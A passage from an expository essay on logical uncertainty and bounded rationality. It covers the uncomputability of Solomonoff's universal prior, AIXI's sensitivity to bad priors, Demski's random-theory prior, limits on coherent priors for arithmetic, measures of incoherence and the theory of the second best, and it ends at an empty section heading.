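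Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios. Suppose the running totals are 0.020 for x and 0.010 for x1, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 0.5. If the program then finds an input that prints x followed by a 0 and adds 0.005 to the total for x, the estimate falls to 0.010/0.025, or 0.4. Another input that prints x1 and adds 0.005 to both totals would bring it back to 0.5. A later estimate can therefore be further from the correct value than an earlier one, and Sterkenburg classifies the predictions as only limit-computable.

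### Putnam's diagonal argument

A cleverer method of calculation wouldn't remove the problem. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Carnap's inductive logic, and a simple version of it shows that no computable predictor learns every computable pattern. Take any program that accepts a finite sequence of bits and returns, as a fraction, the probability that the next bit is a 1. We can use it to build a sequence:

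1. Run the predictor on the empty sequence. If it gives 1 a probability of at most 1/2, write a 1. Otherwise write a 0.
2. Run it on everything written so far, and choose the next bit by the same rule.
3. Repeat the second step forever.

The predictor gives every bit of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it incurs a log loss of at least one bit on each and never settles on the right answers. Yet the sequence is computable, because the three steps are a program for printing it. Another predictor with that program built in would be right every time.

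Carnap's own formula fails on a very simple sequence. With two kinds of outcome and λ = 2, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is (number of 1s + 1)/(number of bits + 2). Suppose we write a 0 whenever this probability is above 1/2, and a 1 otherwise. It starts at 1/2, so we write a 1. It then rises to 2/3, so we write a 0, which brings it back to 1/2. Continuing this way produces 101010, repeating forever. The formula's predictions never reflect this pattern because they depend only on how many 1s and 0s have appeared, not on their order.

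A better predictor fails on a less obvious sequence, but there is always one it fails on that is not much more complicated than the predictor, because the program for that sequence needs only the predictor's program and a short loop. So a computable predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long. Legg asks in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* whether an elegant computable method could be universal at least over large sets of simple sequences, and this bound means that a short program can't be.

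The universal predictor learns every computable sequence, so it can't be computable. Relaxing the requirement to limit-computable predictors doesn't help. Sterkenburg shows that the diagonal argument applies again, with information about which programs halt as an extra input, so no limit-computable predictor does nearly as well as all the others.

### The choice of machine

The definition of M requires a universal computer but doesn't say which one, and the probabilities depend on the choice. Suppose that U and V are both universal, and that 20 bits of input are enough to make either one imitate the other. Any program for U becomes a program for V when we put those 20 bits in front of it, so V's prior for a sequence is at least 2^-20 times U's, and vice versa. The two priors for a given sequence can therefore differ by a factor of up to 2^20, or 1,048,576. The odds between two sequences can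 differ by a factor of up to 2^40, about a trillion, because changing computers can raise one sequence's prior and lower the other's. Carnap's measures depended on vocabulary in a similar way, and a computer whose basic instructions use "grue" and "bleen" would make grue hypotheses short.

A difference of 20 bits hardly matters for long-run prediction. Leike notes that changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant, and here the limit of 1,000 mistakes on pi would rise to 1,020. But nothing limits the translation between machines to 20 bits. For any given sequence, somebody can design a universal computer that prints it when the first input bit is a 1, which gives that sequence a prior of at least 1/2. Sterkenburg therefore points out that the ratio between two universal priors for a given sequence can be anything at all. A guarantee about the long run is not enough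 for an ideal prior, which was supposed to give the correct probability of a particular hypothesis on particular evidence.

We could restrict the choice to natural machines, for instance those that need only short translations to and from some reference machine. But as Leike says, this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

### Agents that choose their own evidence

A bad choice of machine does more damage when an agent uses the prior to act. Hutter's AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, using a universal prior over computable environments. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that some universal priors make AIXI misbehave drastically and that more experience does not always correct the resulting bias.

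Suppose an agent can pull a left lever, which gives a reward of 0.1 a day, or a right lever, which in fact gives 1 a day. Its prior assigns probability 0.95 to a world in which anyone who touches the right lever never receives a reward again, and 0.05 to the true world. The expected reward from the right lever is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 a day, so the agent pulls the left one. Both hypotheses predict the 0.1 it receives, so the 0.95 never changes and the agent never tries the right lever. A predictor with the same prior would do better, because it sees the next bit whether or not it guessed right.

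Leike and Hutter also considered a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it uses a different universal prior from the one that sets the weights. With a suitable choice of weights, any computable way of acting can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. So we can't use this measure to show that AIXI is ideal without an independent reason to prefer one universal prior.

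Adding exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were real. In the lever example, each draw has a 5% chance of leading the agent to the right lever. But if the bad hypothesis were true, the agent would lose everything by experimenting, and it was supposed to use the prior to judge whether that risk was worth taking.

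### Whether the universal prior can serve as an ideal

Solomonoff thought his prior could still be a "gold standard" for induction, which real methods approximate as well as they can. In response to the two main complaints about it, defenders argue that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run, because different universal priors come to agree with probability 1 if a computable measure generates the data. They also argue that the prior's uncomputability doesn't prevent anyone from using it, because a computer can approximate it, for example by running each program for a limited number of steps.

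Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these two answers are in tension. The agreement result applies to the uncomputable priors, but people can only use computable approximations. A computable approximation lacks the guarantee of learning every computable pattern, so two people who approximate different universal priors may never come to agree, however much data they share.

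Sterkenburg's discussion suggests a problem for a defender who replies that she accepts the real universal prior and uses calculations only to estimate its values. To make a prediction, the defender has to stop calculating at some point. If a program determines when she stops, she is using a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction gives a sequence that this predictor never learns. If no program could determine when she stops, she has no procedure that a machine could follow.

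Sterkenburg also doubts that the advice to approximate the prior rules anything out. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal computer that runs only that predictor within the time allowed, so every computable predictor approximates some version of the ideal. The advice has more content once we choose a universal computer, because a longer search then gives a better lower bound on M(x). Sterkenburg allows that there might be good arguments for a particular choice, but they would be arguments for one set of inductive assumptions over another, and people hoped a universal prior would make such arguments unnecessary.

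### Random theories

The prime testers were unsure about a mathematical sentence, but M assigns probabilities to sequences of bits. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, explains why we can't connect the two by numbering all the sentences and letting the nth bit be 1 if the nth sentence is true. Nothing in M connects the bit for a sentence with the bit for its negation, so after learning that a sentence is true, we would still give some probability to its negation being true too. Programs for M also have to print the bits in order, but we learn the consequences of a set of axioms in whatever order we find the proofs.

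Demski instead defined a prior by generating theories at random. We draw sentences from a simple grammar that makes short ones more likely. We keep each sentence unless it contradicts itself or the sentences we have already kept, and we continue forever. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that we eventually keep it.

This prior is coherent. A logical truth never contradicts the sentences we have kept, so we keep it when we draw it, and we are certain to draw it eventually. If A entails B and we have kept A, we can never keep a sentence that rules out B, so we eventually keep B too. The prior also avoids Carnap's difficulty with laws. If each draw has a 1/1,000 chance of producing "everything is F", that sentence has a 1/1,000 chance of being drawn first, so its probability is at least 1/1,000.

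We can't run this process exactly, because no program can recognize every consistent set of sentences. Demski's approximation builds one random theory after another and searches each for contradictions, spending more time on each new theory than on the last. It stops building a theory when the theory contains the sentence in question or its negation. The proportion of theories that contain the sentence approaches its prior probability, because undetected contradictions become rarer. As with M, we can't tell how close the current proportion is.

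### Why no computable function is coherent about arithmetic

No program can compute such a prior to any desired precision, because this is impossible for every coherent function that gives the axioms of arithmetic probability 1. If a program could compute such a function, P, we could use it to build a theory. We would list all the sentences of arithmetic and start with an obvious logical truth, C, which has probability 1.

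1. Take the next sentence on the list, S. Since P is coherent, P(C and S) + P(C and not-S) = P(C).
2. P(C) is above 0, so at least one of the two terms on the left is above 0. Compute both to greater and greater precision until one of them is definitely above 0.
3. If that is P(C and S), add S to the theory. Otherwise add not-S. Let C now stand for everything in the theory so far, joined by "and", and return to step 1.

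For each sentence, this theory contains either the sentence or its negation. It is consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of its sentences, and their conjunction would then have probability 0. It also contains every axiom of arithmetic, because the negation of an axiom has probability 0 and step 2 never selects it. So if a program could compute P, a program could also list a complete and consistent theory that includes the axioms of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel and J. B. Rosser proved in the 1930s that no program can do that, so no program can compute P.

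The pi student could find her digit with more time, but no single program could handle every sentence, however long it ran. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, describe a coherent function as the state of knowledge that a reasoner could reach after thinking forever.

### Checked cases and general truths

Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms of arithmetic don't prove it. Its negation is then consistent with the axioms, so Demski's process sometimes keeps the negation, and the conjecture's probability is below 1. Checking cases can't raise that probability, and the same holds for any coherent function that assigns the axioms probability 1.

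In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) looked for priors that do better with general statements. One of their requirements is Gaifman's condition, which in arithmetic means that the probability of "every number has property F" must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Another, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, is roughly that every sentence that could be true has a positive probability. They proved that priors meeting all their requirements exist.

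But once we add the axioms of arithmetic, Gaifman's condition forces every truth of arithmetic to have probability 1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, for example, each of its cases has probability 1, so the conjecture does too. The same reasoning extends to more complicated sentences built from these. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. Any limit-computable set of sentences can be defined by such a formula, so a prior of this kind isn't even limit-computable.

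A less ambitious goal is a prior that assigns probability 1 only to simple general truths. A Π1 sentence states that every number passes some test that a program can carry out, as Goldbach's conjecture does. A Π2 sentence states that for every number n there is a number m such that the pair passes such a test. The twin prime conjecture is Π2 because it states that for every n there is a pair of twin primes above n. In a 2013 report that MIRI released in 2014, Sawin and Demski considered programs whose probabilities converge to a coherent function that gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. They showed that the function must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some true Π2 sentences.

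If a Π2 sentence is false, there is some number, say 17, for which no m passes the test. "No m passes the test with 17" is a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1, and the false Π2 sentence, which it contradicts, has probability 0. If every true Π2 sentence had a probability of at least 1/100, we could guess that a Π2 sentence is true whenever the program's current estimate is above 1/200, and false otherwise. We might change our guess many times, but we would eventually settle on the right answer for any Π2 sentence.

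No program can make guesses that settle on the right answer for every Π2 sentence. "Program D halts on every input" is a Π2 sentence because it says that for every input there is a number of steps after which D has halted. Given any method that keeps guessing whether programs halt on every input, we can write a program D that uses the method on itself. On input n, D runs the method and checks its guesses about D from the nth onward, halting as soon as one of them is "no". If the guesses settle on "yes", D fails to halt on all large inputs. If they settle on "no", D halts on every input. The method is wrong either way, so some true Π2 sentence must have a probability below 1/100. The same argument works for one in a million.

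A reasoner who becomes certain in the limit of every true Π1 sentence (one with the same logical form as Goldbach's conjecture) will therefore assign probabilities close to 0 to some true sentences with the form of the twin prime conjecture. The alternative is to remain slightly unsure of true Π1 sentences that the axioms don't prove.

### Counterexamples with short names

A coherent prior can also respond badly to statistical evidence. Hahn's note from a December 2013 workshop, *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes an objection by the computer scientist Paul Christiano to Demski's prior. Suppose we learn that exactly 90% of 10^100 logically unrelated sentences are true. If we know nothing else about a particular one of them, its probability should be about 0.9.

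Demski's process reaches the sentences with short descriptions first, and it is equally likely to keep each one or its negation. After about 2 × 10^99 sentences, half of them false, it has reached the limit of 10^99 false sentences, so all the others must be true. The overall proportion is right, but a sentence with a short description, such as number 7, still has a probability of about 0.5. Someone using this prior would expect the false sentences to be among those that are easiest to name, although nothing in the evidence suggests that.

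Christiano suggested choosing the coherent prior that maximizes a quantity resembling entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The mathematician in Hahn's note considers only a finite set of sentences and has to be coherent only within it, much as in Gaifman's local version of coherence, so the non-computability proof doesn't apply. In *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014), Christiano also proposed a practical algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them on observations, with a relaxed requirement of logical consistency to suit a bounded reasoner. He treated mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so that observations could support them.

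### Misleading theorems

A simple computable prior that respects only "and", "or", "not" and "if" can be manipulated if we condition it on theorems as people prove them. Someone who chooses which theorems to present can push the probability of an undecided sentence as low or as high as they like, without presenting anything false. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows this with an argument that he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

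Suppose a student gives Goldbach's conjecture, G, a probability of 0.5. She gives T, a theorem she hasn't seen proved, a probability of 0.4 whether or not G is true. Her teacher proves "if G, then T", which is a theorem because T is. She now rules out the case in which G is true and T is false, and her probability for G falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. G hasn't become any less plausible, since T follows from the axioms whether or not G is true. If the teacher then proved T itself, her probability for G would return to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. But he could leave T unproved and lower her probability for G further by doing the same with another theorem.

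He never runs out of suitable theorems, because there is always a theorem T with a probability of at most 1/2 given G. Otherwise, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given G, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by comparing each probability with 1/2, and logicians have proved that no program can separate them. Proving "if G, then T" at least halves the odds of G, so after ten such proofs the student's probability for G is below 0.1%. Theorems of the form "if not-G, then T" can then raise it above 99.9%.

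A mathematician could mislead herself in the same way, without a malicious teacher, by investigating the consequences of a conjecture but not those of its negation. Demski reports a suggestion that the fault lies in ignoring how the theorems were selected, just as it would be a mistake to infer the colours in a pit of balls without asking how the visible ones were chosen. According to a later note on the post, a way around the result has been found. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes one modified version of his random-theory prior, the Eisenstat prior, as a fundamental advance.

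### What the limit leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues raise a more basic objection to judging a program by the coherent function it approaches. The program could give "N is composite" a probability of 0.4 until it finds a factor or a proof that N is prime, and then switch to 1 or 0. This program and one that started with 0.0002 would both have coherent probabilities in the limit, so the limit gives no reason to prefer the tester who made better use of the ten rounds.

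Inductive coherence is a proposed condition that is stricter. A fast program may list theorems whose shortest proofs grow too quickly for anyone to find them all in time. The probability that an inductively coherent algorithm gives the nth theorem at its nth stage must still approach 1 as n grows, even if the algorithm hasn't found the proof. If a fast program lists groups of three sentences, exactly one of which is true, the sum of the probabilities the algorithm gives each group must also approach 1.

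To show that an algorithm can meet this condition, Garrabrant and colleagues modified Demski's prior. Their version draws random programs that print lists of sentences, and keeps a list if it is consistent with everything kept so far. One short program can print infinitely many axioms, so a theory that needs infinitely many axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, gets a positive probability. However, *A problem with the modified Demski prior* argues, in a proof sketch with an admitted gap, that this prior lacks the good properties of Solomonoff's prior when applied to empirical data.

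## Whether coming closer to an unreachable ideal makes an agent more rational

No program can compute a coherent credence function that assigns probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic, so neither people nor machines can fully meet the ideal. In 1996 the philosopher Lyle Zynda argued that coherence can still be worth approximating. He compared a person forming credences to a machinist making a cylinder on a lathe. No lathe turns out a perfect cylinder, but the specification still lets us judge one cylinder better than another, and it gives the workshop a reason to improve its equipment.

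The comparison works for machine parts because rounder ones fit better and wear more slowly. The benefit of having nearly coherent credences is less obvious, and a person who tries to become more coherent sometimes does worse.

### Judging credences and giving advice

Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can". If rationality requires logical omniscience, people ought to be logically omniscient. Nobody can be, so rationality doesn't seem to require it. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, replies that "ought" has two senses here.

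When we say that a chef ought to make delicious food, we may only mean that cooking well requires it, which is true even if the chef can't do it. In this sense people ought to be logically omniscient, but it doesn't follow that they can be. We also use "ought" for obligations, which we blame people for failing to meet. An obligation does imply an ability, but nobody is obliged to be logically omniscient. So the argument fails on either reading of "ought".

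Smithies points out that we already judge people by standards they can't meet, and he quotes the philosopher David Christensen, who wrote that in epistemology "we need not grade on effort". For example, patients with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced their spouse. They can't give up the belief, but it is still irrational. Most people can meet the standard these patients fail, but Smithies sees no reason why a standard that applies to one person who can't meet it couldn't also apply when nobody can.

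This is a good defence of logical omniscience as a standard for evaluating credences, but not as advice. The pi student could set her credence in the correct digit to 1 in the sense that a burglar could open a safe by dialling the right combination. Both lack only the knowledge of which number to choose, so telling her to be certain of the correct digit doesn't help her find it.

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum evaluates whether a person's beliefs and intentions, taken together, have any rational flaw. He doesn't say what she should do about a flaw or whether anyone should blame her for it.

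### The case for the demanding ideal

Even as a standard for evaluation, a logical ideal needs a defence. In 1993 the philosopher Richard Foley objected that knowing every empirical fact is also an ideal that people can approximate more or less well, yet nobody thinks that falling short of it is irrational. A defence would have to explain why logic should be different.

Smithies answers with a thought experiment about a demon that controls how things seem to us. If the demon makes someone see a table that isn't there, she can believe it is there and still be rational. But if the demon makes contradictions seem true to her and she believes them, Smithies thinks the demon has damaged her rationality, not just misled her.

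In a more ordinary example from Christensen, Kelly has noticed a grizzly cub close by and knows that being near one is dangerous, but doesn't connect the two facts. Cherry also knows that bear cubs mean danger, but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argues that someone who never made Kelly's kind of mistake would be logically omniscient, whereas good reasoning alone would never tell Cherry where the bears are.

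The example is convincing, but Kelly only had to combine two things she knew. It's less clear that a person has reasoned badly if she hasn't found a proof that would take a server 110 days. Smithies agrees that such a person can be reasonable by ordinary standards, which allow for human limitations, but says she still falls short of the ideal. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the ideal should be called "rationality".

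Smithies's own explanation is that logical truths themselves justify us in believing them. On this view, the student was already fully justified in being certain of Peirce's law before she drew a truth table, and drawing it only enabled her to use that justification. Suppose a logician proves a theorem correctly and then learns that somebody has given her a drug that makes most people botch their proofs without noticing. It seems she should become less confident. Smithies has to say that the logician's justification for certainty is unchanged, and that the news about the drug only prevents her from using it. Critics find it dogmatic to hold that an ideal reasoner would stay certain despite such evidence.

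Titelbaum argues that we can't drop logical omniscience completely without also losing ordinary rules of inference. Suppose someone gives a credence of only 0.9 to "if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is mortal", although she knows that Socrates is human. In Garber's framework, which treats the two parts of this sentence as atoms, the following credences are coherent:

- She gives "all humans are mortal" a credence of 0.5.
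- She thinks that Socrates has a 0.8 probability of being mortal if all humans are, and 0.9 if not.

When she learns that Socrates is mortal, her credence that all humans are mortal falls to 0.4/0.85, or about 0.47. An observation that should support the generalization counts against it because she was unsure of a logical truth.

He also derives a form of omniscience without using numbers. It would be odd to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. In general, a rational person should be at least as confident of a proposition as of anything that entails it. Since every proposition entails every logical truth, she should be at least as confident of a logical truth as of anything else.

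But the inference about Socrates is among the easiest in logic, so the example gives no reason to demand certainty about a theorem whose shortest proof would fill a library. Titelbaum takes no side on whether rationality requires only what is sufficiently obvious or accessible to a person, but he notes that anyone who wants this restriction must explain what counts as accessible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would like a Bayesian model in which not everything is instantly accessible, and which makes no assumptions about how the agent stores information, but he thinks it isn't obvious that there can be one.

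### Measuring incoherence

A standard that classes everybody as irrational isn't much use for comparing people. To say that one person is closer to the ideal than another, we need degrees of incoherence.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in not-A. She will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if A is true, and 50 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if A is false. A bettor who sells her both collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned only in passing that people with incoherent credences are open to one.

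Zynda compared people by which parts of their credences are coherent on their own. This method is simple, but it treats credences of 0.7 and 0.5 in two incompatible propositions as equally coherent with credences of 0.99 and 0.99, since in both cases each credence is coherent alone but the two together are not.

The guaranteed loss is 20 cents in one case and 98 cents in the other, but it would double if each ticket were worth two dollars instead of one. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane therefore divided the loss by the size of the bets, which can be measured in more than one way. The 20 cents is a tenth of the tickets' total face value of $2, and a sixth of the $1.20 the person pays for them.

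Another approach measures how far a person's credences are from the nearest coherent ones. Here the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. Each credence has to move by 0.1, so the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

These measures can rank people differently. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, looks for a way to assess all of a person's credences together. Suppose Carol and Dan each have credences in ten unrelated claims and their negations. Carol's are coherent except for one pair, 0.7 and 0.5, while each of Dan's ten pairs is 0.53 and 0.51. If they each buy a one-dollar ticket on every sentence at the price their credence sets, Carol is certain to lose 20 cents and Dan 40 cents, so Dan is more incoherent by this measure. Carol is more incoherent by squared distance, which is 0.02 for her and 0.008 for Dan. Whether one large mistake is worse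 than ten small ones depends on what is wrong with being incoherent.

### When moving closer helps

One answer is that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate. The Brier score of a credence is the squared difference between it and the truth value, which is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. The table adds up the scores for A and not-A.

| Credences in A and not-A | Guaranteed loss | Brier score if A is true | Brier score if A is false |
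|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | $0.20 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.65 and 0.45 | $0.10 | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Moving from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 improves the score by 0.02 whether or not A is true. Moving halfway also improves the score in both cases. So this person can become more accurate without learning anything about A.

We can see why by plotting the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs are the points on the line between them. The shortest path from (0.7, 0.5) to this line meets it at a right angle at (0.6, 0.4), so every step along the path brings us closer to both ends of the line. The Brier score is the squared distance to whichever end is true. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving to (0.6, 0.4) improves the score by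 the squared length of the path, 0.02.

The last row shows that a move towards coherence can reduce accuracy. Keeping the 0.7 and lowering the 0.5 to 0.3 also removes the guaranteed loss, but the score gets worse if A is false. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, found that reducing incoherence and improving accuracy are compatible but not equivalent. They proved that, with suitable measures, certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy.

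In the table, the safe path also reduces the guaranteed loss. Staffel showed in her 2020 book *Unsettled Thoughts* that incoherent people can always find some adjustment with both benefits. But Konek argues in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* that the guaranteed loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide our decisions. For example, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 lead to the same guaranteed loss as credences of 1 and 0.2, but a person with a credence of 1 in A would stake everything she owns on A and be ruined if it is false. Konek prefers proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, under which a coherent person expects her own credences to score best.

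These results concern a single moment, and new evidence can undo an improvement. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that her barometer will fall. She gives "the barometer falls and it rains" and "the barometer falls and it doesn't rain" 0.3 each, although they should add up to 0.5. If the barometer doesn't fall, she gives rain and no rain a coherent 0.25 each. After checking the barometer, she updates by dividing the two credences that match what she saw by 0.5. If it fell, her credences in rain and no rain both become 0.6, and she is further from coherence. If it didn't, they both become 0.5, and she is perfectly coherent. Two people with identical credences could therefore end up with different degrees of incoherence because they looked at different barometers. Babic (2021) concludes that comparisons of rationality between incoherent people depend too much on luck.

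### When nobody can tell which way is closer

In the betting example, the person could see how to improve. Now suppose a logician has a credence of 0.5 in S, a sentence of pure logic that is either a theorem or refutable but is too complicated for her to tell which. The only coherent credence in S is 1 if it is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable, so hers is incoherent either way.

She could give herself an even chance of being coherent by tossing a coin and becoming certain of whatever it indicates. If she guesses right, her Brier score for S is 0, and if she guesses wrong, it is 1, so her expected score is 0.5. If she keeps her incoherent credence of 0.5, her score is 0.25 either way, which is better.

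Small steps don't help either. If S is a theorem, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 improves her score from 0.25 to 0.16, but if S is refutable, it worsens her score to 0.36. The average of the two is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 she gets by staying at 0.5. The theorem about safe paths still holds, since one direction is certain to make her more accurate, but she can't identify it without knowing whether S is a theorem.

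Some skill at recognizing theorems wouldn't necessarily justify certainty. If she picks correctly 60% of the time, her expected score is 0.4 if she becomes certain of her pick and 0.24 if she gives it a credence of 0.6, which is slightly better than the 0.25 she gets by staying at 0.5. Certainty beats 0.5 only if she is right more than 75% of the time, and even then a credence equal to her success rate does better, unless she is always right.

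These conclusions depend on how we measure distance. If we used the plain gap between credence and truth instead of its square, the blind guess and the credence of 0.5 would both have an expected score of 0.5, and the logician who is right 60% of the time would get her best expected score by becoming certain of her pick. That is a reason to prefer the squared gap, since a good measure of reasoning shouldn't reward exaggerated confidence.

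Smithies describes a similar case with a list of 50 theorems and 50 sentences whose negations are theorems. Someone who can do no better than chance should give each a credence of 0.5, for a total Brier score of 25, although a very lucky guesser could score a perfect 0. Smithies concludes that being nearly rational can't just mean having credences close to the ideal ones. He proposes that credences approximate the ideal when they rest on reasoning that is closer to ideal reasoning.

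That correctly denies the lucky guesser any credit. But an ideal reasoner would prove or refute each sentence, and neither the guesser nor the person who stays at 0.5 has begun a proof. It's hard to see how closeness to ideal reasoning alone could explain why staying at 0.5 is better. The expected scores do explain it, but they depend on how often this person picks correctly, which is a fact about her abilities rather than the ideal.

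### The theory of the second best

Economists call a general version of this problem the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. If something prevents us from meeting one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting the remaining conditions may no longer be the best we can do. Ideally, for instance, paper manufacturers would compete and pay for the pollution they cause. A monopolist keeps its price high by making less paper, so it also pollutes less. If nobody can make manufacturers pay for pollution, breaking up the monopoly may do more harm through extra pollution than good through cheaper paper.

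An ideal reasoner is certain about S, one way or the other, and she is right. The logician can become certain whenever she likes, but if she does so without knowing which answer is right, her expected Brier score doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Other requirements are safe to meet alone, such as the requirement that her credences in S and not-S add up to 1. If those credences were 0.7 and 0.5, she could move them to 0.6 and 0.4 and become more accurate, whether or not S is a theorem. The advice to satisfy as many requirements of the ideal as possible doesn't distinguish between these cases.

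The same thing happens in practical decisions. Smithies borrows an example from the philosopher Gary Watson about a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But he is so angry that he might hit his opponent with the racquet, so he should leave the court immediately. Walking over would be closer to what a perfectly calm player does, but more dangerous than leaving.

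DiPaolo (2019), in *Second best epistemology*, distinguishes norms of perfection, which describe how an agent must behave to be perfect, from norms of compensation, which describe how imperfect agents should make up for their imperfections. He argues that the advice to take our own fallibility into account is a norm of compensation.

Christensen's example of a bet illustrates the difference. A logician who has proved a theorem and checked the proof several times is offered a bet of her house against a nickel that the proof is correct. An ideal reasoner would be certain of the theorem and take the bet. But with a $300,000 house, the bet is favourable only if the chance of a mistake is below about one in six million, and few people check proofs that reliably. Smithies agrees that the logician should refuse by ordinary standards, but holds that ideal standards require her to take the bet.

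The distinction lets us say both things without contradiction, but it doesn't show that people should compensate for their fallibility. Schwarz makes this point about disagreements between equally well-informed people. Some philosophers think that whoever judged the evidence correctly should stick to her view and accept the risk of being badly wrong. Schwarz is inclined to disagree, but would like an argument. Christensen's case provides one, because people who regularly accept such bets will eventually lose their houses. The Brier scores provide a similar argument for the credence of 0.5 in S. Both arguments rely on the results of following a policy rather than on how closely the policy resembles what an ideal reasoner would do.

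### Closeness to coherence is not closeness to a correct prior

Measures of incoherence compare each person's credences with the coherent function nearest to them. If someone's credences in A and not-A are 0.7 and 0.5, the nearest coherent function assigns 0.6 and 0.4; if they are 0.2 and 0.1, it assigns 0.55 and 0.45. Nobody has to decide which of these functions is correct, so the measures would still work if Sobel and other critics were right that no correct measure of support exists. For the same reason, one can test a language model for consistency without an ideal prior.

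However, these measures don't show which of two coherent people has judged the evidence better. The two reasoners who gave the 90-red urn priors of 1/2 and 1/100 are both at distance 0 from coherence. So is the person who is 99% sure that the sun will never rise again. If there is an ideal prior, hers could still be very far from it.

A different difficulty arises in mathematics, where the better reasoner can be further from coherence. For anyone certain of the axioms, the only coherent credence is 1 in a provable sentence and 0 in a refutable one. Suppose N is one of the rare composites that pass ten rounds of the primality test. The tester who gave "N is composite" a credence of 0.0002 is then further from coherence than the one who gave it 0.4, although the first made better use of the evidence.

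Her advantage shows up if we score many numbers instead of one. Very few numbers that pass are composite, so if each tester gave the same credence every time, the first's average Brier score would be at most about 0.0002 and the second's would be about 0.16.

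## Standards that depend on the resources an agent has

When we compare the two prime testers by their average scores, we judge what they do with a limited amount of calculation, not how closely their beliefs match those of an all-knowing reasoner. The economist Herbert Simon called for standards of this kind in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his aim of replacing the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that suits the information and computing power organisms actually have.

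Simon mostly studied "satisficing", or searching until an option meets a preset standard. Someone who takes the first two-bedroom flat they find under £1,000 a month is satisficing. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian wrote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that this work described how various people and organizations behave, but gave no general account of how a limited agent ought to reason.

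### The cost of thinking

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general standard in 1971. He contrasted ordinary or "type I" rationality, which maximizes expected utility, with "type II" rationality, which also takes into account the resources that deliberation uses.

Suppose the pi student can pay 5 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the quadrillionth digit is a 7. With a credence of 1/10, she expects a profit of 5 cents. If she computed the digit first, she would buy the ticket only if it was a 7, for an expected profit of 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 cents, so the computation is worth 4.5 cents to her. It would keep a server busy for months, which would cost more than that, so she should buy the ticket without computing the digit. Savage complained that the standard theory required her to compute it anyway.

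Bayesians often say that one should never turn down free information, a principle also named after Good. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler notes that apparent exceptions are usually explained by saying that the information was not really free. In mathematics this is easy to see, because the student already has all the information and only the thinking takes effort.

Good's rule takes her incoherent 1/10 as given, though. Good later called such time-limited estimates "dynamic probabilities". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that they can't be expected to obey the probability axioms because obeying them takes computation. The rule doesn't determine which dynamic probability the student should have. If she had started with a credence of 1/2, she would have been willing to pay 40 cents for the ticket.

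A bounded agent also has to decide what to think about. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess program with a time limit for each move. To be type II rational, it must examine whichever positions lead to the best move it could find in the time. But working out which positions those are may take far longer than examining them. If the program treats choosing the positions as a further decision that itself takes time, it must also decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

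### The best program for a machine

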